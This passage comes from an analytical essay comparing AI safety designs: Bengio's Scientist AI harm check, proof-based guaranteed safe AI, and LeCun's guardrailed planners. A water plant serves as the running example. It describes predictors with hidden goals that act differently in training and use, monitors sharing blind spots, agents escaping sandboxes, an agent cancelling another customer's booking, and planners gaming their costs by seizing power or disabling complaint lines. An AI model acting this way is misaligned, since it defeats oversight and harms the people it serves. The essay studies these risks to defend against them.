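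C_bad only needs to be small relative to the rarity of the coordinated errors. In the chatbot example, suppose training doubles the frequency of each error from 1% to 2%. C_bad is then 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³'⁰¹⁰, yet the product is still around 10⁻¹⁶'⁹⁹⁰. If training instead raises each error to 100%, the product is 1. Bengio and colleagues expect the exponent of C_bad to grow at most in proportion to the number of coordinated errors. But in this example the exponent of the rarity grows in proportion to the same number, so requiring more errors doesn't settle whether the product is small. The appendix makes a further assumption about the geometry of each band to get a rarity that grows much faster, with the total number of questions the Predictor can answer.

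The paper proposes experiments on both numbers. For R_shell, researchers would train many networks from independent random starts and search for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. For C_bad, they would take networks with the same loss, choose a stand-in for danger, such as underestimating every spike in a month of records, and test whether gradients, curvature or the optimiser's internal state predict which networks show it. If they predict it well, that would suggest training can find the dangerous networks.

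These tests can refute the claim much more easily than they can confirm it, because finding a thousand harmless networks in a row is about as likely if one network in a million is harmful as if one in a billion is. Adding noise to training might keep C_bad down, but that needs testing too.

A weaker result holds without the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then safe if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail check. That condition has to be assumed or verified separately, because many answers that each pass the check could add up to a large risk. The weaker result also doesn't rule out a dangerous Predictor appearing partway through training.

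Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee requires training a model from scratch rather than fine-tuning an existing one. An existing model, unlike a random network, may already contain hidden goals. But fine-tuning is cheaper, and Bengio expects an early "scrappy" system that probably won't meet the theorem's conditions. LawZero's first working products, which it plans to demonstrate in 2027 according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), may well lack the guarantee.

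### An optimiser inside the Predictor

Removing the reward for consequences may not be enough to keep hidden goals out. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how training can produce an inner optimiser, a search process inside the network with an objective of its own. A Predictor has to forecast chess players, companies and governments, all of which plan, and one compact way to do that is to be able to plan. Training could therefore build a general search process just because it improves predictions. Its objective might match good prediction on the training questions but differ elsewhere.

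Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound counts Predictors by their behavior. Whatever its internal workings, a dangerous Predictor has to keep giving low harm estimates in a coordinated pattern, and they expect such patterns to be rare at every level of loss. A minimum share of the training questions must be about harm, so that these errors raise the loss. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry out plans that depend on keeping notes.

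This reply has the advantage of not depending on what is inside the network, but it moves the objection into C_bad. C_bad compares trained networks with random networks at the same loss, and gradient descent may reach that loss by building general search far more often than random sampling would. If general search makes hidden goals more likely, the correlation between training and danger has a cause and can't be dismissed as an unlikely accident. The Predictor's lack of memory offers limited protection, because every copy has the same weights and could work out the same plan afresh for each question. A network that could tell training from use might also answer the harm questions well during training without increasing its loss.

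So the inner-optimiser objection and the argument for a small C_bad seem to be the same dispute. The experiment on matched networks addresses that dispute directly, which is a good reason to run it early on small models.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the water-pressure example, forecasts of 10% and 97% would each be correct if published, so the evidence about pipes and pumps doesn't determine which one the Predictor should give. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post about question-answering systems, discusses how such a system should choose. Telling it to pick whichever forecast is better for humanity would bring back the alignment problem that people hoped to avoid by building an oracle. The post's preferred solution is an oracle that ignores the effects of its own predictions.

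Bengio and colleagues instead have the Predictor forecast those effects explicitly. The scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability that the pressure will fail if the company publishes 10%, and the answer is 10%. If the company publishes 97%, the answer is 97%. If it publishes 50%, the answer might be 80%, because some residents would fill their baths, so 50% would be a false forecast. Each of these questions has a single honest answer. The scaffold then chooses among the forecasts that remain true once published, using a rule that people have written down and can audit. A sensible rule here would choose the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, so the company would publish 10%.

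Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once it is published. For example, an operator might cut the chlorine dose whenever the forecast probability of a spike exceeds 50%. A forecast above 50% would then prevent the spike, while a lower one would let it happen. In that case, the scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to the probability of a spike after publication.

This answers the objection for the Predictor. What happens in the town that evening still depends on which forecast the company publishes, but the choice is now made by code that an auditor can read. Whoever writes the tie-breaking rule has some power over events, and making the Predictor more honest won't correct a bad rule.

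### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound covers only the risk that a Predictor turns out to be dangerous because it has hidden goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that much falls outside it.

| Outside the guarantee | How it could look at the plant |
|---|---|
| Honest mistakes from too little data or computation | All the sensors missed a spike, so the next forecast is too low |
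| Hazards that the data don't reveal | Nobody has recorded how a new disinfectant reacts in old pipes |
| A rigged prior or dataset | A supplier contributes only the readings that flatter its pumps |
| Human misuse | Somebody uses accurate forecasts to do damage |
| Adversarial queries and injected instructions | A carefully worded question gets a low harm estimate |
| Agentic scaffolds built on top | A planner uses the forecasts to run the pumps |
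| Several Predictors interacting | Two towns' Predictors forecast each other's demand |
| Beliefs that the network can't put into sentences | The network encodes a fault that no question brings out |
| Corrections for finite data and training | A rare question gets an overconfident answer |

Published critics have mostly addressed the programme's 2025 papers, but some of their points still apply. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, examines an earlier harm bound by Bengio and others, which holds only if the true theory of the world is among the hypotheses the system considers. The post argues that checking this condition is about as hard as the original safety problem. The 2026 bound doesn't need the condition, because it measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, but showing that this estimate is right about the actual water would still require it.

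*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another forum post, points out that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it. Consequence-invariance wouldn't prevent this answer, since the Predictor would have no hidden goal in giving it. The post also doubts that a system can learn what causes what without taking actions. This seems too strong, because a Predictor can learn from experiments that other people have run. Learning causes from the plant's log is harder, though. If operators raise the dose only when the river is muddy, the Predictor can't use the log to separate the effect of the dose from that of the mud, so its forecast for a high dose in clear water may be wrong even if it has no hidden goal.

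The exclusions matter for deciding where to put effort, because even perfect training of the Predictor would not remove any of those listed in the table. Bengio's ranking of the risks also suggests putting effort outside the Predictor's training. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than losing control of AI, partly because he now sees a technical path to preventing loss of control.

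Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, call Scientist AI and controls on the surrounding system complementary. They sort the failures behind several recent incidents with AI agents into ten kinds. Two are primarily failures of the model, five are failures of the surrounding system, and three involve both. These counts don't measure how much each kind matters. In one incident, a user asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another customer's booking. A better model might not have tried this, and a booking system that checked who owned the reservation would have blocked the attempt.

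The plant's current model is small and only predicts chlorine levels from sensor readings. Hidden goals are unlikely to cause a failure there, and the engineer's year would be better spent on almost anything else. Hidden goals become a bigger concern as the Predictor becomes more capable and more people act on its answers. LawZero's guardrail check gets its harm estimates from the same Predictor, so a hidden goal there could distort the forecast and disable the check.

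## Checking predicted harm before an output is released

The guardrail check runs after the Predictor produces an answer and before anyone sees it. By design, training does not account for the consequences of answers, so the scaffold has to deal with them afterwards by sending the Predictor two more questions.

### One answer at a time

Someone first has to describe a harmful event, H, in a sentence that will turn out true or false. At the plant, H could be "the chlorine at the tap goes above 4 milligrams per litre before noon tomorrow". Suppose the operator asks how likely the chlorine is to stay within that limit if they switch the pumps to the high setting, and the Predictor outputs 97%.

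The scaffold then queries the Predictor for the probability of H if it releases that answer. The operator is equally likely to feel reassured and switch the pumps to high, which carries a 3% risk of H, or to leave them alone, which carries a 1% risk, so the probability of H is 2%. If the scaffold withholds the answer, the operator will leave the pumps alone, so the probability of H is 1%.

The check compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

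```
rise = log-odds(0.02) − log-odds(0.01) = −3.892 − (−4.595) ≈ 0.70

if rise ≥ α:  withhold the answer
otherwise:    release it
```

With a threshold of α = 0.5, the check blocks the answer because of what the operator would probably do next, even though the 97% was an honest estimate and may well have been correct.

Both questions are about causes, so ordinary correlations would give the wrong result. The plant's records might show more trouble on evenings when the system stayed silent, simply because the check silences it on bad evenings. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold request a prediction of what would happen if it set this one output directly while the rule for every other output stayed the same.

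The log-odds scale makes the check strict about rare events. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% is 0.69 in log-odds, so α = 0.5 blocks it too, although the added risk is a hundred times smaller than in the operator's case. The check is much more lenient near the middle of the scale, where a rise from 50% to 62% passes at 0.49. This is a poor fit for a treatment plant but makes more sense for catastrophes, which start out improbable. A limit of half a percentage point on the plain difference would pass an answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.5%, even though that is a rise of 3.9 in log-odds.

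The definition also limits how close to 0 or 1 a probability can get, which can make the check less strict. Log-odds become infinite at those extremes, so the scaffold treats any probability below a small floor as equal to the floor, and does the same near 1. If the plant sets the floor at 0.1%, then 0.01% and 0.02% both count as 0.1% and the answer goes through. However, the check also misses a hundredfold rise from 0.001% to 0.1%.

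An earlier version of the rule did not compare the risk of an output with the risk of saying nothing. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) proposed refusing any action whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold. On a night when a spike already has a 10% chance, a 5% threshold would block even advice that would lower the chance to 6%. The newer check allows that advice because it lowers the risk.

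The threshold also has to allow for the Predictor's errors. If each log-odds figure could be off by 0.1, their difference could be off by 0.2, so a plant would have to set α at 0.3 to stop every true rise of 0.5. The most accurate of the ordinary language models in Potash's test was off by 0.34 on average. If the two figures were off by that much in opposite directions, no positive α would be low enough to stop every such rise. The error in the difference is probably smaller, because many errors affect both figures. For example, if the Predictor misestimates how often the dosing valve sticks, both estimates shift the same way and most of the error cancels.

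### A limit on the whole deployment

Suppose the check passes twenty answers in a row, each of which raises the log-odds of H by 0.4. If these increases add up, they total 8, which multiplies the odds of H by e⁸, or about 3,000. A risk of 0.01% would rise to 23%.

For this reason, Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, A_safe, on the rise in log-odds over the whole deployment. Under their safety bound, a Predictor counts as dangerous if the rise exceeds A_safe, and a low α doesn't guarantee that the rise stays within this limit.

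If the deployment has a known length, A_safe can work like a budget. If the plant sets it at 1, the odds can grow by a factor of 2.7, and twenty answers could have 0.05 each. Alternatively, the scaffold could keep a running total. After two answers at 0.4, it would have to withhold a third at 0.4 because only 0.2 would be left.

Either scheme needs the individual rises to account for the total, and designers would have to prove that they do in any concrete design. For example, two operators might each ask about a higher dose at their own pumping station, when both stations feed the same main. Each dose is safe alone, but together they put the tap water over the limit. The second check can catch this if its context includes the first answer, but the definition doesn't require it to. The paper leaves another option to future work, resetting the total for each new session, but this would miss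 a slow build-up across sessions.

### The worst plausible theory

The Predictor's harm estimate is in effect an average over many theories of how the world works, so it can be low even when a minority of theories correctly predict harm. In the 2023 talk, Bengio described a robot in front of two doors, with two theories that fit everything it has seen. In one theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. In the other, the cake is on the left and nothing happens on the right. If the theories are equally likely, a robot that adopts one at random and goes for the cake kills people a quarter of the time. A robot that keeps track of both theories takes the right-hand door, because neither theory predicts deaths there.

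The choice gets harder with more theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the true risk for this case. The method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction κ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps.

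Take four theories about an untried mix of chemicals at the plant:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the mix causes H |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 30% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average risk is 5.4%. With κ = 0.1, the method keeps only A and B, and the bound is 2%. With κ = 0.05, it keeps C as well, and the bound rises to 30%. With κ = 0.01, it keeps all four, and the bound is 90%.

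If κ is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method never drops that theory, however much data arrives, so the true risk never exceeds the bound. The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average when the data come from that theory. The chance that this posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is therefore at most δ, and above that level the theory always passes the κ test.

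Unlike this version, a simpler one requires independent data points. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm, which is C in the table. The simpler version holds once there is enough data, but the theorem gives no way to tell how much is enough.

The assumption about the prior is demanding. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million, which seems generous for a complete theory of a town's water, and the plant accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, κ has to be below one in 20 million. At that setting, almost any theory that makes an alarming prediction about the mix remains under consideration, and the plant may never be able to use the mix. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory isn't among the candidates.

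Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones, one of 1,024 possibilities, determines the average payout of each arm. The agent learns about the string from its winnings and prefers arms that it expects to pay well, but the machine explodes if a single payout is too high, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each type of guardrail.

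With κ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With κ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. At high κ, it overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. It usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%.

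The researchers also tested a guardrail that was given the true risk of every action, which it would normally have to estimate. It still allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action, since 25 actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one. A_safe is meant to address this accumulation of risk, which better estimates don't prevent.

LawZero's 2026 check uses one averaged probability from the Predictor, so it is closer to the plain-average guardrail, and the 2024 bound doesn't cover it. The slot-machine experiment suggests that the loss from averaging is small, but the true theory there was always on the list and started with the same probability as the others. Those conditions are about as favourable as possible for an average. In the plant example, the average would give the untried mix a 5.4% chance of harm even if theory D were true.

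Neither paper tests a guardrail on a working AI agent, though LawZero intends that use. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI will first be used to evaluate the actions of other AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and to block those whose risk crosses a threshold. LawZero says the evaluation would cover the other system's history as well as the proposed action, which could help with harms that build up over several steps. In the slot machine experiment, the safest guardrail hardly let the agent play, so a useful trial would report how many harmless actions the check blocks as well as how many harmful ones it catches.

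### Proof instead of an estimate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires more than an estimate from a neural network. Its framework has a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes mathematically, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a certificate that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. In the strongest case, the certificate is a formal proof. The check doesn't depend on how the AI produced the output or on whether anyone understands the AI's internals.

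At the plant, the specification could be that chlorine at the tap stays below 4 milligrams per litre for the next day. Suppose the plan adds 3,000 grams of chlorine an hour, and the world model allows any flow between 800 and 1,200 cubic metres an hour. Concentration is highest at the lowest flow, where it is 3,000 / 800 = 3.75 grams per cubic metre, or 3.75 milligrams per litre. Some chlorine decays on the way to the tap, which lowers the concentration further. The plan therefore meets the specification at every flow in the range, and checking this requires no simulation.

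The proof applies only while the flow stays within that range. If a large factory closes for the day and the flow drops to 700, the concentration at the tap reaches 4.3, which is over the limit even though the mathematics was correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of failure. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a valid proof meets its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The plant plans in ten-minute steps, or 144 a day. With ε at one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is 87% for a day and about 1% for a month, so a long guarantee needs an extremely accurate world model, however good the proof is.

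People are especially hard to model, so the framework allows the world model to list everything the operator might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier can then require the plan to be safe in every case. This again makes the verifier overly cautious, since the list will include things that no sensible operator would do.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough for this kind of check. The paper answers that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which seems right. It also argues that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a verifier has to cover every route an attacker could take, and the attacker needs only one that works.

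The two approaches are closer than the contrast suggests. Bengio co-wrote both papers, and the definition of guaranteed safe AI accepts an estimated bound on harm that improves with more computation. But "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks specifications from 0 to 7. It gives a 2 to a natural-language sentence interpreted by a black-box system, which seems to describe LawZero's H, and a 3 to a hand-written formal rule for a limited property, such as the 4 milligram limit.

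Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on such guarantees since 2024 through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme originally aimed to show that a "gatekeeper" could let powerful AI run things like energy networks under mathematical guarantees. Its director, Nora Ammann, explains in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that it changed direction because AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to verification tools and dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which include work on containing AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027.

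Water and wastewater operations are still on Ammann's list of possible applications, but software comes first because security is urgent and a program's behaviour is much easier to specify exactly than a town's. The thesis cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. The retreat from gatekeepers means that a proof-based check for something like the plant is further off than it looked in 2024. The retreat was mainly about timing and adoption, so it isn't evidence that the mathematics fails.

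### Naming the harmful event

Both approaches need someone to define the harm. "Chlorine above 4 milligrams" is easy to check, but it leaves out too little chlorine, which can make more people ill. "Somebody gets ill from the water" covers both, but leaves open how ill they must be and who decides. The event also needs a short deadline. If H is "the chlorine goes over the limit in the next ten years", and this happens on 2% of nights, then both probabilities are close to 1, their difference is practically zero, and the check never blocks anything.

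A Bayesian predictor handles vague wording by averaging over the possible readings, weighted by their probability. Suppose H is "the water harms residents". On the more likely reading, with 70% probability, harm means illness, and releasing the answer leaves the risk at 1%. On the other reading, harm also includes bad-tasting water, and releasing the answer raises the risk from 1% to 11%. The combined risk rises from 1% to 4%, an increase of 1.4 in natural log probability, so the check withholds the answer. A less likely reading can therefore block an answer if it raises the predicted risk enough.

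Bengio and colleagues describe a subtler difficulty in the 2024 paper. While the sensor works, "the chlorine went over the limit" and "the sensor recorded the chlorine going over the limit" fit the data equally well, so no amount of past data can distinguish them. Their predictions differ once something interferes with the sensor, and a plan that disables it looks safe under the second theory. A cautious guardrail that considers both theories can prevent the first act of tampering, provided that the definition of harm includes tampering.

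Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm, H, that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that H doesn't need to be perfect, because it affects only the check and the analysis of the system. This reply is fair when the check filters the Predictor's own answers, since nothing trains the Predictor to look for gaps in H. It is much weaker when the check screens the actions of another company's agent, which may have been rewarded for finding any action that gets the job done. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. A planner that searches through many options is more likely to find them.

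### When withholding is dangerous

Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume for this check that silence is the cautious choice, and they say that situations where silence is risky need separate analysis. The formula still accounts for part of that risk. If the tap is likely to exceed the limit unless the operator gets advice, the probability of H under silence is high, so good advice passes.

The check measures only the risk of H, so it misses other harms. Suppose heavy rain washes bacteria into the river and the right response is a higher chlorine dose, which raises the risk of too much chlorine from 1% to 2%. The check withholds the recommendation and the operator keeps to the usual dose. The check has worked by its own measure, because the chlorine risk stays at 1%, but people get ill from the bacteria. A second check for illness would reveal the conflict, but someone would still have to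 decide which harm matters more.

Refusals can also give information away. A saboteur who asks about twenty additives may learn which ones are dangerous from the questions that get no answer. If a refusal reveals as much as the answer would, the formula's two probabilities are almost equal and, strangely, the check releases the answer.

Blocking an action is harder than withholding an answer. If the check stops the next pump command in the middle of a high-dose flush, the pumps may stay at the high setting. An agent therefore needs a fallback, such as returning to a low dose, and someone has to show that the fallback is safe from whatever state the plant is in. One arrangement in Ammann's thesis combines the main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and all three are certified as a single system. This seems right, because without a safe backup, both allowing a command and blocking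 it can be risky.

### Shared blind spots

Engineers like backups because independent failures rarely coincide. If a forecast misses one spike in a hundred, and an independent check also misses one in a hundred, both will miss only one spike in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues use this arithmetic for a self-driving car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor. It doesn't apply to LawZero's check, because the Predictor that made the forecast also estimates the harm. The combined failure rate could therefore stay close to one in a hundred.

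The check works better when the Predictor's uncertainty reflects its lack of evidence. A wide spread of plausible theories raises the estimated risk, and Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating the Predictor's error separately so that the threshold can tighten when that error is large. This helps with known gaps, but when the Predictor is confidently wrong, the error estimate is useful only if it comes from a source other than the Predictor.

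Guarding another company's agent has an advantage here, since the agent and the Predictor are different models and may make different mistakes. It is hard to guess how different those mistakes will be, because both models will probably have learned from much of the same text. The plant also has a cheaper independent check, a second chlorine sensor that closes the dosing valve at 3.5 milligrams, whatever the forecast. The sensor needs no world model, but it only works for harms that an instrument can detect in time. It would not help against an AI that was slowly persuading its operators to switch off the monitoring.

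## Building safety into the planner's costs and constraints

A guardrail check runs on an output that the system has already chosen. LeCun would put the safety earlier, in the score that the planner uses to compare plans, so that dangerous plans lose during the search. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out that score in three short equations:

```
C(s)  = IC(s) + TC(s)
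IC(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + ...
TC(s) = v₁ × TC₁(s) + v₂ × TC₂(s) + ...
```

Here, s is a predicted state, IC is the fixed intrinsic cost and TC is the learned critic. At the plant, IC₁ could be the cost of running the pumps and IC₂ how far the tap exceeds its limit, in milligrams. The planner adds up C(s) over the predicted states and searches for the plan with the lowest total.

### Fixed terms, a learned critic and adjustable weights

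LeCun's examples of intrinsic cost terms resemble an animal's drives. A robot might have a high cost for excessive force or heat ("pain") and for a low battery ("hunger"), and a low cost for human company or for meeting a new situation. He argues that writing an objective is easier than programming the behaviour directly, and that the result copes better with surprises. A planner that minimises excess chlorine can work out a response to a burst main, whereas a rule that closes the dosing valve at 3.5 milligrams covers only one situation. He says neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour.

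The critic estimates costs that arise beyond the planner's forecast. The plant's planner looks one hour ahead, but suppose chlorine takes three hours to reach the furthest tap. A huge dose would then look harmless because no harm occurs within the hour. To train, the critic takes an old state from the agent's memory, predicts the intrinsic cost some time later, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error. After enough nights, it would learn that a large dose leaving the plant at ten o'clock leads to a high cost at one.

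The limit is fixed, but three hours ahead, the planner can apply it only through a learned estimate. A critic that was never trained on a dose of that size may greatly underestimate the cost.

The configurator sets the weights u and v to suit the task. Before a pipe flush, for example, it might lower the weight on excess chlorine because flushing needs a stronger dose. Reweighting can bypass the fixed cost, since a term with a weight of zero has no effect even if its formula can't be changed. LeCun seems aware of this danger and suggests that the configurator should only reweight the intrinsic terms, because anything more elaborate could make the basic drives, including the safety guardrails, hard to control. It would be safer still if the configurator couldn't change the guardrail weights.

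LeCun says more about guardrails in the 2024 lecture, where he applies the guardrail costs to every state along the predicted path and the task cost to the final state. Checking every state matters because a limit on the final state alone would allow a large dose of chlorine at midnight if the level were back at 1 milligram by six in the morning.

The lecture also proposes guardrails at every level of a hierarchical planner, in which a high-level plan sets the goals for more detailed ones. For example, the high level might choose Thursday for flushing the north main, and the low level would then choose the pump settings. Each level needs its own guardrails because higher levels use more abstract representations, and a model that plans in terms of days and districts may have no variable for chemical concentrations at the tap.

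### A price or a limit

Designers can give a planner the same safety rule in two forms:

```
penalty:     minimise    running cost + w × excess
constraint:  minimise    running cost
             subject to  chlorine ≤ 4 at every predicted step
```

The excess is the number of milligrams by which the predicted peak goes over 4. Suppose the weight w is 30 and the planner has two schedules to choose from tonight:

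| Schedule | Running cost | Predicted peak (mg per litre) | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady dosing | 120 | 2.0 | 0 | 120 |
| One large dose | 70 | 5.0 | 30 | 100 |

The large dose saves 50 and incurs a penalty of 30, so the penalised planner chooses it and overdoses the town. The constrained planner rejects that schedule because the predicted 5.0 breaks its constraint. It doses steadily instead, and would do so however large the saving.

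Neither form helps if the forecast is wrong. If the world model predicts a peak of 3.8 for the large dose, both planners choose it, and the tap still reaches 5. (A planner's search also tends to seek out errors like this one.)

Raising the weight helps, but it is hard to know how far to raise it. In the first example, any weight above 50 would make the planner dose steadily. If the large dose raised the level at the tap to only 4.2, the weight would have to be above 250, because the penalty would apply to just the 0.2 of a milligram over the limit. A fixed penalty for any violation, however small, would solve this problem, though a big enough saving could still outweigh the penalty.

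LeCun's equations use the penalty form. His lecture slides describe a planner that minimises the task and guardrail objectives together, and Meta AI lists the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints as one contributor to the agent's discomfort. A practical reason for using penalties is that LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the planner can calculate how a small change to an action would affect the cost and adjust the action to reduce it. A proportional penalty gives the planner a slope to follow, whereas with a hard limit the cost jumps at the limit and is flat on either side. He accepts that some costs will have jumps and says the planner may then need another kind of search. The sampling planner at the plant doesn't have this problem because it can discard every schedule that breaks the limit.

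Penalties also have an advantage in an emergency. If the tap already reads 4.3, every schedule breaks the limit for the next ten minutes, and the constrained planner has nothing to choose from. The penalised planner still picks the schedule that brings the chlorine down fastest. Control engineers often combine the two by setting a strict limit and letting the planner exceed it, at a very large penalty, only when no schedule meets it.

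Constrained reinforcement learning, which trains a policy under safety limits, often adjusts the weight automatically, raising it while violations exceed an allowance and lowering it when they fall below. This usually controls the average over many episodes, so a policy could meet its allowance and still overdose the town one night.

A designer also has to choose which prediction the limit applies to. In LeCun's lecture, the world model can produce several plausible futures, and the planner can prepare for either the average or the worst of them. If tonight's demand for water could lead to peaks of 3.1, 3.4 or 4.9 milligrams, the schedule passes on the average of 3.8 but fails on the worst case. The worst case seems the better choice for a safety limit, although it brings back the problem of the overcautious guardrail.

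### Safe "by construction"

In December 2025, LeCun claimed that a system of this kind is safe "by construction". One of his examples is a robot sent to fetch coffee. If a person is standing in the way, a guardrail should stop the robot from running them over. Another is a robot holding a kitchen knife, which needs a guardrail against swinging its arm while people are nearby.

LeCun contrasts objective-driven systems with language models, which developers make safer by fine-tuning (further training on examples of good behaviour). Fine-tuning makes bad outputs less likely, but an unusual request can still produce one. An objective-driven system checks each new plan against its guardrails, however unusual the request. In a talk reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he also said that almost none of today's agentic systems can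 predict the outcome of their actions, which he thinks might be dangerous. That claim is too strong, because a current agent can often describe what a command will do before running it. However, nothing in the model forces the agent to put that prediction through a fixed test before it acts.

This construction guarantees something narrower than safety. If the guardrails are true constraints and the planner searches properly, the chosen plan will satisfy them according to the world model. If the guardrails are penalties, the plan may violate them even according to the world model, as the saving of 50 shows.

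LeCun's 2022 design can also act without the planner, in a mode called Mode-1, where a policy network picks the action. He includes it because planning is slow and ties up the system's only world model. The policy learns by copying the planner's past choices, and when it acts it uses neither the world model nor the cost. On an ordinary night at the plant, it would probably copy the planner well. If a factory closed unexpectedly and the flow dropped, it might choose a dose that the planner would have rejected. Its safety would then depend on how well it generalises from its training. LeCun objects to fine-tuned language models for the same reason. Designers could fix this by having the world model and the guardrails test each Mode-1 action too, but this would lose some of the speed.

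The guarantee also depends on someone writing the right guardrail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Forlini's (2026) interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the enclosures that should have contained the agents. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do. If so, the same could happen in his own programme, because an objective-driven agent with the same task and no guardrail against leaving the sandbox would have no reason to stay inside.

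LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has given little detail about how it would build the guardrails. Its home page says its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails", which is the language of constraints, but doesn't include a design. According to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, AMI's Michael Rabbat told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans.

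### Costs that concern people

Chlorine is an easy case because the designers can write the limit as a formula and measure the result. LeCun also wants cost terms for things like empathy, and Steven Byrnes thinks the proposal fails there. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost to make a capable AI care about people or stay under their control.

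He starts with the drives that LeCun does list. If an AI has a cost for a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it can reduce its expected cost by getting control of its power supply. Pain and curiosity lead to similar results. He says that deleting those three terms wouldn't be enough, because a capable planner with almost any goal can benefit from more control over its situation, and that the system may need curiosity to learn at all.

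LeCun proposes a set of social drives as a counterweight, such as one that assigns a low cost when the AI perceives joy in nearby humans. The 2022 paper doesn't explain how to compute this cost, so Byrnes tries to fill in the steps. In his version, people watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict the scores, and the designers freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. An AI with this intrinsic cost could score very well by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

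Byrnes doesn't say that the AI would necessarily do this. He argues that two learned components have to work far outside their training data. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to estimate the future cost of plans that nobody has tried. The planner makes both tasks harder because it searches for low scores. In one example, an AI that likes watching films of happy people starts editing its own films and finds that certain odd textures lower the cost more than any real person's happiness does.

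Something similar could happen at a water company. Suppose the planner's designers want residents to be satisfied and use the number of complaints as the cost. A planner that controls only the pumps can lower that number by improving the water, or perhaps by moving a change in taste to the middle of the night. A planner that also runs the company's phone system could take the complaints line out of service. The cost function works tolerably for the first planner but fails badly for the second.

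In the comments on the post, one reader replied that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's representation of a scene, so it wouldn't have to judge raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network to generalise. But people would then have to label internal states that they can't read, and the representation keeps changing as the world model learns, while the cost module has to stay the same. Another reader proposed letting the world model learn slowly enough for people to update the cost module to match. That would limit the quick adaptation that makes a world model attractive.

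LeCun doesn't seem to have answered the post directly. A reader commenting on a separate forum post about his paper describes a 2019 exchange between LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and concludes that LeCun doesn't think in terms of giving AI the right values. On this reading, LeCun expects engineers to add safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly. That approach is reasonable for the coffee robot and the kitchen knife, because a designer can limit the force of a collision, or the speed of a blade near a person, without first working out what makes people happy. It is weaker for an AI with many ways to affect people, because the designers would have to think of the harmful ones in advance. Byrnes still considers the problem open, and in December 2025 he called for a field of reward function design.

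### Reading the plan

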